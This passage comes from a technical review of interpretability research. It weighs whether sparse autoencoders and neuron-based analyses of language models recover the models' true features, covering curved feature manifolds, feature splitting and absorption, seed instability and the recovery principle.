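where α is the starting day and β is the number of days added. The formula needs both coordinates of both quantities and multiplies them together. Small networks trained only on modular sums use circles in a similar way, according to earlier studies that Engels and colleagues cite. A description with seven separate atoms for days and seven for amounts needs a table of 49 sums, and it gives no reason why the week wraps around. For the large models the evidence is less complete, since showing that an answer depends on a circle is easier than showing that the model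 rotates it.

As with the weekly circle described earlier, what fails is the assumption of one-dimensional atoms, while additivity survives. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the sense of lying in a linear subspace. They propose keeping the sparse sum and replacing each single direction with a small block of dimensions, so that the activation is

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers (two for a circle), each matrix Vᵢ places it in its own subspace, and the subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular. Defenders of linear dictionaries can accept this with little difficulty, although someone still has to discover which dimensions belong together.

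### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a whole computation on curved features. It studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, so it must add up their lengths to track its position in the line, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

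They found the running character count on a feature manifold, a curved set of activation vectors, inside a low-dimensional subspace. A straight line would represent this count poorly. If the activation for 80 characters were 80 times as long as the activation for one, the difference between 79 and 80 would be tiny compared with the total length. On a curve, the vectors can all have similar lengths, and their directions can be similar for neighbouring counts and very different for distant ones.

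Because the counts lie on a curve, a rotation can also measure the space left on the line. In a simplified version, each character takes up 2° on a circle, so a count of 74 sits at 148° and a line width of 80 at 160°. An attention head compares two vectors through something like a dot product. If the head first rotates the count by 12°, the two vectors align when six characters remain, and the dot product falls on either side. With 20 characters left, the vectors are 28° apart and their cosine is 0.88. Heads with different rotations would peak at different distances, and together they could determine the remaining space. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that twist the count curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line.

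The last step is linear. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along roughly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. If six characters remain and the next word has eight, the model starts a new line. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account by intervening on the model, and also found character sequences that disrupt the count.

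Like the circle, the curve violates the assumption of one-dimensional atoms. It also strains the assumption of layer-locality, because the explanation lies in how one curve rotates relative to another between layers, and a dictionary fitted at one layer shows only where the curve is. The model's sparse latents did pick out the count, each responding to a range of positions in the line. But if ten latents covered the count and ten covered the line width, describing one rotation could take up to a hundred pairwise interactions. Gurnee and colleagues still argue for keeping features and combining them with a geometric view. Defenders of linear dictionaries can also point out that the curve combines with other features by ordinary addition and that the decision itself is linear.

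### Knowledge that has no atom

In all these examples, the network stores the variable somewhere. Lewis Smith, whose 2024 essay distinguished the weak and strong hypotheses, asked what would follow if some of a network's knowledge were not stored as a variable. Smith, then working on SAEs at Google DeepMind, drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criticism of the assumption that a system can only compute with what it explicitly represents. An explicit representation is a part of the system that stands for something, such as a cell in a spreadsheet. Tacit knowledge is a disposition to behave in certain ways, and it doesn't require a separate part that stands for what is known.

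Smith's main example is chess. AlphaZero, a chess program that searches many moves ahead, may prefer move A to move B partly for explicit reasons, since its evaluation network contains readable information about the strength of a position. But much of its skill comes from the search. If it prefers A because a search 200 moves deep gave better results on average after A, that reason may exist only in the operation of the whole system. The choice of A must appear somewhere, but finding it would reveal only the decision, which an observer could learn by watching the move.

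The regress objection is more general. Saying that a player finds a legal move by consulting a mental picture of the board doesn't explain how the player works out the legal moves from the picture, which is nearly the original problem. If that process consults another representation, the same question arises, so at some point the system must act correctly without consulting one. Many small circuits could together implement the rule for how knights move, with no "knight rule" vector among them. Smith makes a similar point about an atom that is active on Arabic text. A researcher who finds it learns something about how the network stores the result, but the network could have computed that result by recognising the letters or by recognising the grammar.

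This argument is against the strong hypothesis, or more exactly the hope that a long enough list of atoms would fully describe the network. It doesn't challenge the five assumptions, which concern how stored features are arranged, because a network could meet all of them while acting on knowledge it never stored. The argument matters most for plans to make a model safe by listing its features and checking for dangerous ones. Smith notes that many animals behave as if they aimed to leave as many descendants as possible without representing that goal anywhere, and a model's goals could be tacit in the same way.

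Defenders can fairly ask for an example in a language model. Smith himself would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, so AlphaZero shows only that tacit knowledge is possible. The claim is also hard to test, because when researchers fail to find an atom for something a model can do, the knowledge may be tacit, or the atom may exist in a form no one has recognised. The regress argument shows that some processing must work without a further representation, which any defender accepts, but not how much of a network's knowledge works this way.

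In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that the regress had probably always refuted the claim that every atom has a single human-readable meaning. He finds it more defensible to claim that atoms are the network's main internal format, whatever they mean, but is still sceptical of this too. He thinks dictionaries are useful "much more as an approximation and exploratory tool" than as a search for the model's true variables.

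### Computing takes more width than storing

A related objection rests on a counting argument by Adler and Shavit, which limits networks that compute with superposed features. Suppose a network has 100,000 yes-or-no inputs, and each output is the logical AND of one pair of them. There are about five billion pairs, so specifying the pair for one output takes about 32 bits. The network's weights have to contain this information for every output. In a network of fixed depth, the number of weights is proportional to the square of the width, and each weight holds a fixed number of bits, so the number of outputs can grow only about as fast as the square of the width.

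This limit doesn't apply to storage, because random directions work for storing features whatever the features mean. A layer that computes a hundred million outputs must be at least about ten times as wide as one that computes a million. By the three formulas in the earlier table, a layer that stores the results, with ten active at a time, needs to be only 25% to 40% wider. Shi and colleagues therefore treat storing features and computing new ones as separate problems.

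The gap means that an SAE could find a million directions in a layer without the next layer computing with a million variables. Many of the directions could pass through the next layer unused, or could be by-products, like the ANDs that a linear map can read from a random network before training. The dictionary may still describe the stored vector correctly, so none of the five assumptions has to fail. But a layer-by-layer description leaves out the map from one layer to the next.

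Transcoders are a partial remedy. They use a sparse dictionary to predict the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) from its input, so they try to describe what the MLP does as well as what a layer represents. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It applies to a network design that must be able to compute every task in a large family, whereas a trained network computes one particular set of functions. If those functions follow a pattern, they need far fewer bits than an arbitrary list of pairs.

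Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, applies the distinction to transformers. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where many layers must share the same space, but not among the hidden units of the MLPs. She thinks interference in both places would add too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She presents this as a belief about typical, well-trained models near full capacity. If she is right, the parts of a transformer that do most of the nonlinear computation may not need a learned dictionary.

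### Neurons as the atoms

Researchers at the AI startup Goodfire reached a similar view in October and November 2026 by studying neurons, the hidden units of an MLP. Interpretability researchers had largely abandoned neurons because many seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. For example, one well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured over half the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Researchers usually attributed polysemanticity to superposition, because a layer with more features than neurons must use some neurons for several features.

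In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread this evidence, including some of the original examples, which he had helped to find. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Almost no neuron in the same image model's last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, adding architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons are now easy to interpret. He attributes most of the remaining oddities to neurons whose function expanded step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

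In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative values as two separate "poles". He classifies about 90% of poles as having one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% as having two related jobs. Another 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these shares depend on how many weak responses one includes and on what counts as one thing. The gap between this 90% and the 1.7% for GPT-2 is partly due to different criteria. The 1.7% counts neurons for which a written explanation predicts most of the variation, while the 90% counts poles whose responses were judged to belong together.

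A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' values to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that was far more important than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong responses from the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing it. The simulation is the harder test, since almost any description that gets the subject right is enough to tell the passages from random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

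Research outside Goodfire supports part of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron promoted the word "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

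None of this conflicts with linearity. An MLP neuron adds its value times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). If neuron i has the value nᵢ and the fixed vector dᵢ, the output of the MLP is

n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ + … + nₘdₘ,

apart from any constant offset. This has exactly the form of a linear dictionary, with the neurons' values as latents and their output vectors as atoms. The sum is exact, because it is how the network calculates the output. Uniqueness is no longer a problem either, because the atoms come from the network's weights and not from a second round of training. What Goodfire disputes is the need to learn a dictionary. If the network's own atoms are readable, an SAE may only replace them with an approximation.

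Sparsity is the dictionary assumption most in doubt here. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, a pseudonym, 2026) fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, or roughly 4,600 for each of the largest model's 62 layers. Vompa's SAEs used 32 latents to describe a layer, but not under the same limit on loss, so the comparison is loose. Goodfire reported that the model it studied kept 7.8% of its active neurons, but that figure left out a shared expert that is active on every token. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% under Goodfire's rule.

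A list of 286,000 active parts can be too long to serve as an explanation, even if it is accurate and each item is readable. The list might be shorter for a particular behaviour, since most of the neurons that help predict a token may be irrelevant to the question being asked. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main function.

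testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern, which is that the results depend on the texts used. Interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour that nobody expected, so the post asks for tests on patterns that a model must learn within a single prompt, on gibberish, and on prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. Neurons that are easy to describe on familiar text may be harder to describe there.

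Other researchers doubted that the essay changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of the study of magnitude codes, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's figures can both be right, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them jointly produce an answer.

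Cammarata agrees that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. The circles and curves make this a serious gap. If separate neurons responded to Monday, Tuesday and the other days, each would have a clear description, but the list of descriptions would split the circle into separate days, just as an SAE can. Neurons also exist only in the MLPs. The residual stream has no comparable ready-made units, and the attention heads that twist the counting curve read directly from it.

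## Whether larger dictionaries come closer to the model's own features

SAEs reconstruct residual stream activations better as the number of atoms in the dictionary grows, and the improvement is regular enough to predict. Reconstruction would improve if the extra atoms matched more of the model's features, but it would also improve if they only approximated some other structure more finely, as a polygon with more sides fits a circle more closely.

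### Covering a circle with atoms

Suppose a feature takes values on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has N atoms spaced evenly around it, only one of which can be active at a time. The hardest points to reconstruct lie halfway between two neighboring atoms, at an angle of π/N from each. The best multiple of either atom leaves an error of sin(π/N). That error is 0.26 for 12 atoms and 0.03 for 100, and the variance explained over the whole circle rises from 97.7% to 99.97%. Two perpendicular atoms used together would reconstruct every point exactly if their weights could be negative.

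The dictionary of 100 atoms gives a better reconstruction than the dictionary of 12. But each of its latents represents an arc of 3.6 degrees, and the feature itself is not divided into arcs.

A sparsity penalty can favour these arcs because adding atoms can reduce the total size of the weights. Averaged around the circle, that total is 4/π, or about 1.27, with two signed atoms, and 1 with an atom pointing at every point. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. The SAEs reduced their loss in this way, using dozens of latents before the gains stopped. On some higher-dimensional spheres, they could use at least 10,000.

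This could stop a larger dictionary from finding more features. If one common feature lies on a curve, an SAE may lower its loss more by adding another latent along that curve than by giving a rare feature its first latent. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. The outcome depends on how slowly the gains from adding latents along the curve shrink and how quickly frequency falls from the most common feature to the rarest. Neither rate is known for a real network.

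The same experiments give a reason to doubt that this happens in practice. Real features vary in intensity, so their points lie at different distances from zero. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs used only about two latents per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis. The encoder's form may explain this, because a ReLU latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of about 0.97, a latent is active over a 30-degree arc of a circle of radius 1, but over about 120 degrees at radius 2 and nowhere at radius 0.5.

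Michaud and colleagues also checked whether published SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B divide curves finely among many atoms. If they do, many atoms should point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE the researchers examined closely, those neighbours never became active in over 250 million tokens. The researchers leave open whether SAEs waste many atoms on curves.

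### Curves in a language model

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a curve. The SAE *captures* the curve when a small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it, as two signed atoms do for a circle. It *tiles* the curve when different atoms cover different stretches. *Dilution* is in between, where the sets of active atoms overlap heavily from point to point, but no small group reconstructs the whole curve.

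They first tested this on artificial data, made by adding together points from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. The SAE had 512 latents, and the result depended on how many could be active at once. With very few active, the SAE split the shapes among unrelated atoms. It captured them best with about four active, and with more than that it spread them across redundant atoms. The number of atoms was the same throughout, so an SAE can have enough atoms to capture a shape and still fail to capture it.

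They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as dimensions and 64 to 256 of them active. For each of several known curves, such as those for temperature, colour and the days of the week, they added atoms one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. If an SAE had captured a curve, the variance explained would have levelled off once they had added as many atoms as the dimensions the curve occupies. It kept rising well past that point, which indicates dilution.

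To represent years, most of the SAEs learned some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, and others that responded to the decade. No single latent shows that 1989 and 1990 are consecutive, though a person might find digits and decades sensible categories.

These results are averages over SAE types and curves, and the widths differ only by a factor of two, so they don't show whether dilution decreases in much larger dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, so poor reconstruction is not the cause of the dilution.

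A diluted dictionary still contains the geometry, but it is hard to work out which atoms belong together. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping atoms by cosine similarity, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this method failed to separate the atoms for days, colours and temperature. Atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is negative even though they belong together. Grouping atoms by how strongly the activity of one predicts the activity of another, whether positively or negatively, worked better. It also revealed a curve they had not been looking for, which encodes the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard such grouping as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

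### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries also divide features that have no obvious curvature. In an early Anthropic example, a small SAE had one latent for text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters. A larger SAE had three, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Splitting may be harmless if the larger SAE keeps the broad latent alongside the narrow ones, but often it does not.

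One way to lose the broad latent is absorption. Let the parent feature be "starts with L" and the child feature be "London", with atoms a_p and a_c and weights z_p and z_c. The parent is active whenever the child is. The two contributions can be rearranged as

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p − z_c) a_p + z_c (a_p + a_c).

Both sides are the same vector. On the word "London", with both features at strength 1, the left side has two active latents. On the right, the weight on a_p is 0, so only the combined atom a_p + a_c is active. If a_p and a_c are perpendicular and of length 1, and the combined atom is rescaled to length 1, the sum of the weights falls from 2 to about 1.41. Sparsity training therefore favors a dictionary in which the "starts with L" latent is active on every word that starts with L except London.

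Only a dictionary large enough to have an atom for London can do this, so adding atoms can create the problem. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that absorption was more common in wider Gemma 2 SAEs and in those that allowed fewer active latents. To detect splitting, it trained classifiers to predict a word's first letter from a limited number of latents, and counted the letter as split if allowing one more latent made the classifier much more accurate.

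Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether an SAE of any size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible units. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated information it already had, but these could replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE.

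The insertions that helped support the defenders, because they show that a larger dictionary finds new information as well as dividing up the old. The replacements fit their view less well, because some resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". As in the playing-card problem, a larger dictionary can use fewer active latents by giving each combination its own atom.

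Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first, which split many of them into recognisable parts. An atom for Einstein became a sum of atoms for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This shows that the atom is not a basic unit of the dictionary, but it doesn't show how the model represents Einstein. The second SAE would split an atom that had absorbed its parent features in the same way, even if the model also had a separate direction for Einstein.

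### What changes with the random seed

If a dictionary found the model's own features, training it twice should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. Just 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

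In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other SAEs. They counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had an atom whose cosine similarity to the latent's own atom was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of them, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer.

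Removing latents from the stable half damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are rarely active. The unstable latents tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the dictionary training on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no latents were stable, so stability seems to reflect something the model learned. Automatically written explanations could still score well on the random model, so a plausible explanation is weaker evidence of learning than a latent's reappearance.

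How consistently SAEs return the same atoms also depends on their type. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents for each input. SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but at a similar level of sparsity they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

The unstable atoms changed from seed to seed, but the space they covered changed much less. The main directions of one SAE's unstable atoms fitted another SAE's unstable atoms nearly as well as the atoms they came from. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds use different axes for the same region. In an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, they placed 20 features in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the latents for those 20 reappeared only about 25% of the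 time. A plane has only two dimensions, so many sets of atoms can describe 20 directions within it about equally well.

The evidence for GPT-2 is weaker than this example suggests. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable atoms spread over 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Agreement on a region that large is much weaker than agreement on a plane. The researchers also say they have not shown that this causes every unstable latent.

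Curves would have a similar effect, because one can tile a circle starting from any point. Bhalla and colleagues therefore expect instability if features are curved, and don't take it as a sign that SAEs have found nothing. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise predicts that dictionaries trained from different seeds will match more reliably on subspaces than on single directions within them. On this view, researchers should compare groups of atoms across dictionaries rather than assume that each atom is a feature.

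### The recovery principle

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), who also calculated how many features a layer can store, makes the best recent case for larger dictionaries. It assumes that the linear picture is exactly right and derives what SAEs of different sizes should then find.

They postulate that a fixed list of M true atoms exists, and that every activation is a sum of at most K of them with non-negative weights. The atoms must also be distinct enough for different sparse sums to give clearly different activations. From this they prove that the true dictionary is unique in a strong sense. If the inputs include every combination of K atoms at varied strengths, any other exact dictionary sometimes needs at least K active atoms. An exact dictionary with fewer than M atoms in total sometimes needs at least 2K.

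Their example is a person who always sees a tree beside a pavement, and so invents one word for both. The word shortens descriptions until the person has to describe a tree alone, which takes two words, the invented one and another meaning "without the pavement". The playing cards show why the theorem needs such varied inputs. Many combinations never occur because no card has two suits, so the theorem does not rule out a dictionary with one atom per card.

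Peng and colleagues' main theorem, which they call the recovery principle, applies to dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Suppose a dictionary has room for m atoms, allows the right number to be active, and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. It then approximately recovers every true atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms ranked below the m-th most common. A larger m leaves fewer atoms below that rank, so the dictionary recovers more atoms, starting with the most common. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems, and they provide proofs checked in the formal language Lean.

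If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, m. A dictionary 32 times larger is therefore guaranteed to recover fewer than six times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues drew three predictions from the theory and tested them on SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents.

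- *Many atoms in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.* Of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% in one model and 69.4% in the other had a match at all five larger sizes.
- *SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms common to both.* Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across pairs of training sets. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.
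- *A broad latent that disappears through splitting should return in a large enough SAE.* Across three hierarchies of letters, places and species, SAEs recovered both broad and narrow categories best at the two largest sizes.

The letter "a" shows this disappearance and return. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of inputs with that beginning that activated the latent for "a".

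| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with one parent feature and two child features, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one atom learns a blend that is active for all pets. With two atoms, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general atom disappears. With three, it can learn a separate atom for each feature. Their theory also allows a child feature to be stronger than its parent. If "London" has strength 1.5 and "starts with L" has strength 1, the absorbed version needs a weight of −0.5 on the parent, which an SAE cannot produce. Absorption would work poorly on inputs like this, which would discourage it if they are common enough.

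The number of active latents may matter more than the number of atoms. The smaller SAEs in this experiment allowed 32 active latents and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller ones too, the dip for the letter "a" disappeared. This suggests that splitting comes mainly from limiting the number of active latents too strictly, so it might continue in a larger dictionary that keeps a strict limit.

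Matching by direction can also mislead. A cosine similarity of 0.7 counts as a match, and an equal blend of perpendicular "pet" and "dog" atoms has a similarity of 0.71 with "pet", so a latent that split could be counted as one that persisted. Two results make this less of a worry. In the blends for the letter "a", the parent's share was only about 0.35, too small for a match. And when Peng and colleagues compared latents by when they were active instead of by direction, 60% and 66% still persisted.

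The postulate is hard to reconcile with some curved features. Tracing a full circle centred on zero with non-negative weights takes at least three atoms. Any three atoms in one plane have some combination, with positive or negative weights, that cancels to zero, and the postulate forbids this. A circle centred away from zero avoids this problem, because three perpendicular atoms with non-negative weights can trace it. Peng and colleagues argue that correlated atoms can produce the curves others have reported, and they found small sets of latents that reproduce the curves for dates and colours.

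### Whether the findings conflict

A survival rate of 70% can be compatible with 30% agreement between seeds, because the number of reproducible latents can grow while their share falls if a large dictionary contains a long tail of rare ones. Thirty percent of 131,000 latents is about 39,000, nearly ten times the size of the dictionary in which 70% survived. Peng and colleagues found that common latents were more likely to persist, and the stable latents in GPT-2 were also more common, active on 0.44% of tokens on average, against 0.18% for the unstable ones.

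The disagreement is about rare latents. According to the recovery principle, rare latents in a small dictionary are blends that a larger one will separate into true atoms. If instead training with each seed produces arbitrary axes within a shared region, that region has no true atoms, and a larger dictionary will only produce different axes.

Two results from GPT-2 support the second explanation, but neither is conclusive. More training reduced the share of unstable latents but left it at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. That experiment did not vary the number of atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that raising the limit from 32 to 80 active latents increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%. If strict limits were the main cause of instability, the share should have fallen. However, a limit above the true number of active features would give the SAE spare latents with no feature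 to match. A more direct test would train several seeds at each size and check whether the unstable latents in the small SAEs are replaced in the large ones by atoms that are the same across seeds.

The two sets of experiments also used different kinds of network. Peng and colleagues studied two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector for comparison with other texts. An embedding is a network's final output, and programs usually process it with simple sums and products, so a linear dictionary may suit it unusually well. The curves for counting and for weekdays came from inside language models, where later layers still process the activations nonlinearly. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the next thing to test.

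Another test of whether atoms match features is to combine two inputs. If they match, the latents for "yellow shovel" should include those for "shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found that sufficiently wide SAEs passed this test on artificial data built from 70 known features. On the language model Gemma 3 270M, however, adding adjectives before a noun switched off some of the noun's latents. The result on artificial data supports larger dictionaries where the features do add. The Gemma result is ambiguous, because the model itself may represent a shovel differently after reading "yellow", in which case dropping some latents would be correct.

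### When the encoder is at fault

As the capacity results implied, a one-pass encoder can give the wrong latents even when the dictionary contains the right atoms. For example, a dictionary might have three atoms in a plane, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with only one active at a time, at a strength between 0 and 1. The latent for a₃ should be zero whenever a₁ or a₂ is active. The encoder computes this latent by applying a ReLU to w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. To stay at zero for a₁ and a₂ at full strength, neither w₁ nor w₂ can exceed −b. The most sensitive encoder that does this has w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1, apart from scale. For a₃ at strength s, the sum is 1.4s − 1, which is positive only if s is above about 0.71, so the encoder misses a₃ at lower strengths.

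Matching pursuit, a sparse coding method that picks atoms one at a time, as Vompa's step-by-step SAEs do, handles this case correctly. When only a₃ is active, at strength 0.5, the input is (0.3, 0.4), and its dot products with the three atoms are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The method picks a₃ because it has the largest dot product, and subtracting its contribution leaves a residual of zero.

The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using a fixed encoder instead of solving for each input's latents. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that, in a setting where sparse optimisation can recover the true latents, SAEs with the usual type of encoder must have an amortisation gap.

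*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) built an SAE that uses matching pursuit as its encoder and keeps the linear reconstruction. On artificial features arranged in a tree, with parents perpendicular to their children, this SAE preserved the relations between features, both within a level and between levels, while ordinary SAEs distorted them. Vompa's SAEs gave a similar improvement on real activations. The encoder and the dictionary were trained together in these experiments, so a better encoder may also have led to better atoms.

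Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separated the dictionary's errors from the encoder's. They generated activations from known sparse features, trained SAEs on them, and tested whether the latents could predict a feature's value when features appeared in new combinations. Given the true dictionary, an iterative solver was about 97% accurate even with 10,000 features. Keeping the SAE's learned dictionary and replacing only its encoder with the same solver barely improved recovery of the true features, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

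In these experiments, the atoms were a greater weakness than the encoder. More data did not fix the SAEs, but it did help an older method that uses the solver throughout training. That method recovered 100 features almost perfectly from 1,000 examples, with an average correlation of about 0.98. With 10,000 features, the correlation was only about 0.3, although the data were still exact sparse sums. On Gemma 2 2B, where nobody knows the true atoms, the same method with 16,384 latents classified texts correctly 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a linear probe on the raw activations.

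The controlled experiments used data built to meet the linear assumptions, so curved features cannot have caused the errors. A large dictionary can therefore miss a model's features even when a linear dictionary could describe them exactly, because training becomes harder as the number of features grows.

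## What dictionaries leave out and how much it matters to behaviour

Every dictionary trained on a large language model leaves a residual. Defenders can regard it as noise, or as rare features that a larger dictionary would find. Critics suspect it holds some of the computation that dictionaries misdescribe. Researchers report the size of the residual in three ways, which people often confuse.

### Three measures of error

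*Unexplained variance* is 100% minus the variance explained. Anyone with a set of activations can calculate it without running the rest of the network.

*Substitution loss* is the rise in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

A circuit is a diagram of how latents in different layers affect one another and the output on a given prompt. Researchers add the residuals to the diagram as "error nodes" so that the totals match the real model. *Error share* is the fraction of the influence on the output that comes from these nodes.

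The share of variance a dictionary leaves unexplained doesn't determine how much the omission affects the model's output. Suppose an activation has two independent parts, p with a variance of 94 and q with a variance of 6, and later layers use only q. A dictionary that captures only p leaves just 6% of the variance unexplained but ruins the output, while one that captures only q leaves 94% unexplained and does no harm. In practice, Vompa's two SAEs for Qwen3-4B explained the same share of the variance but had very different effects on the loss.

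Error share can also differ from substitution loss, because it usually counts influences without regard to sign. If latents contribute 10 to an output token's score, and two error nodes contribute 5 and −5, removing both error nodes leaves the score at 10. The substitution loss is zero, but the error nodes have half of the influence. Conversely, when two tokens have almost equal scores, removing error nodes with a tiny share of the influence can change which token the model ranks first.

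### A floor under the unexplained variance

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of increasing size on GPT-4 activations and fitted a curve to how the error fell as the SAEs grew. The curve fitted much better when they added a constant, which represents error that no number of atoms would remove. They had not expected this, and suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise.

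Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the same pattern in public SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents. For a dictionary of N atoms, the unexplained share of the variance was about

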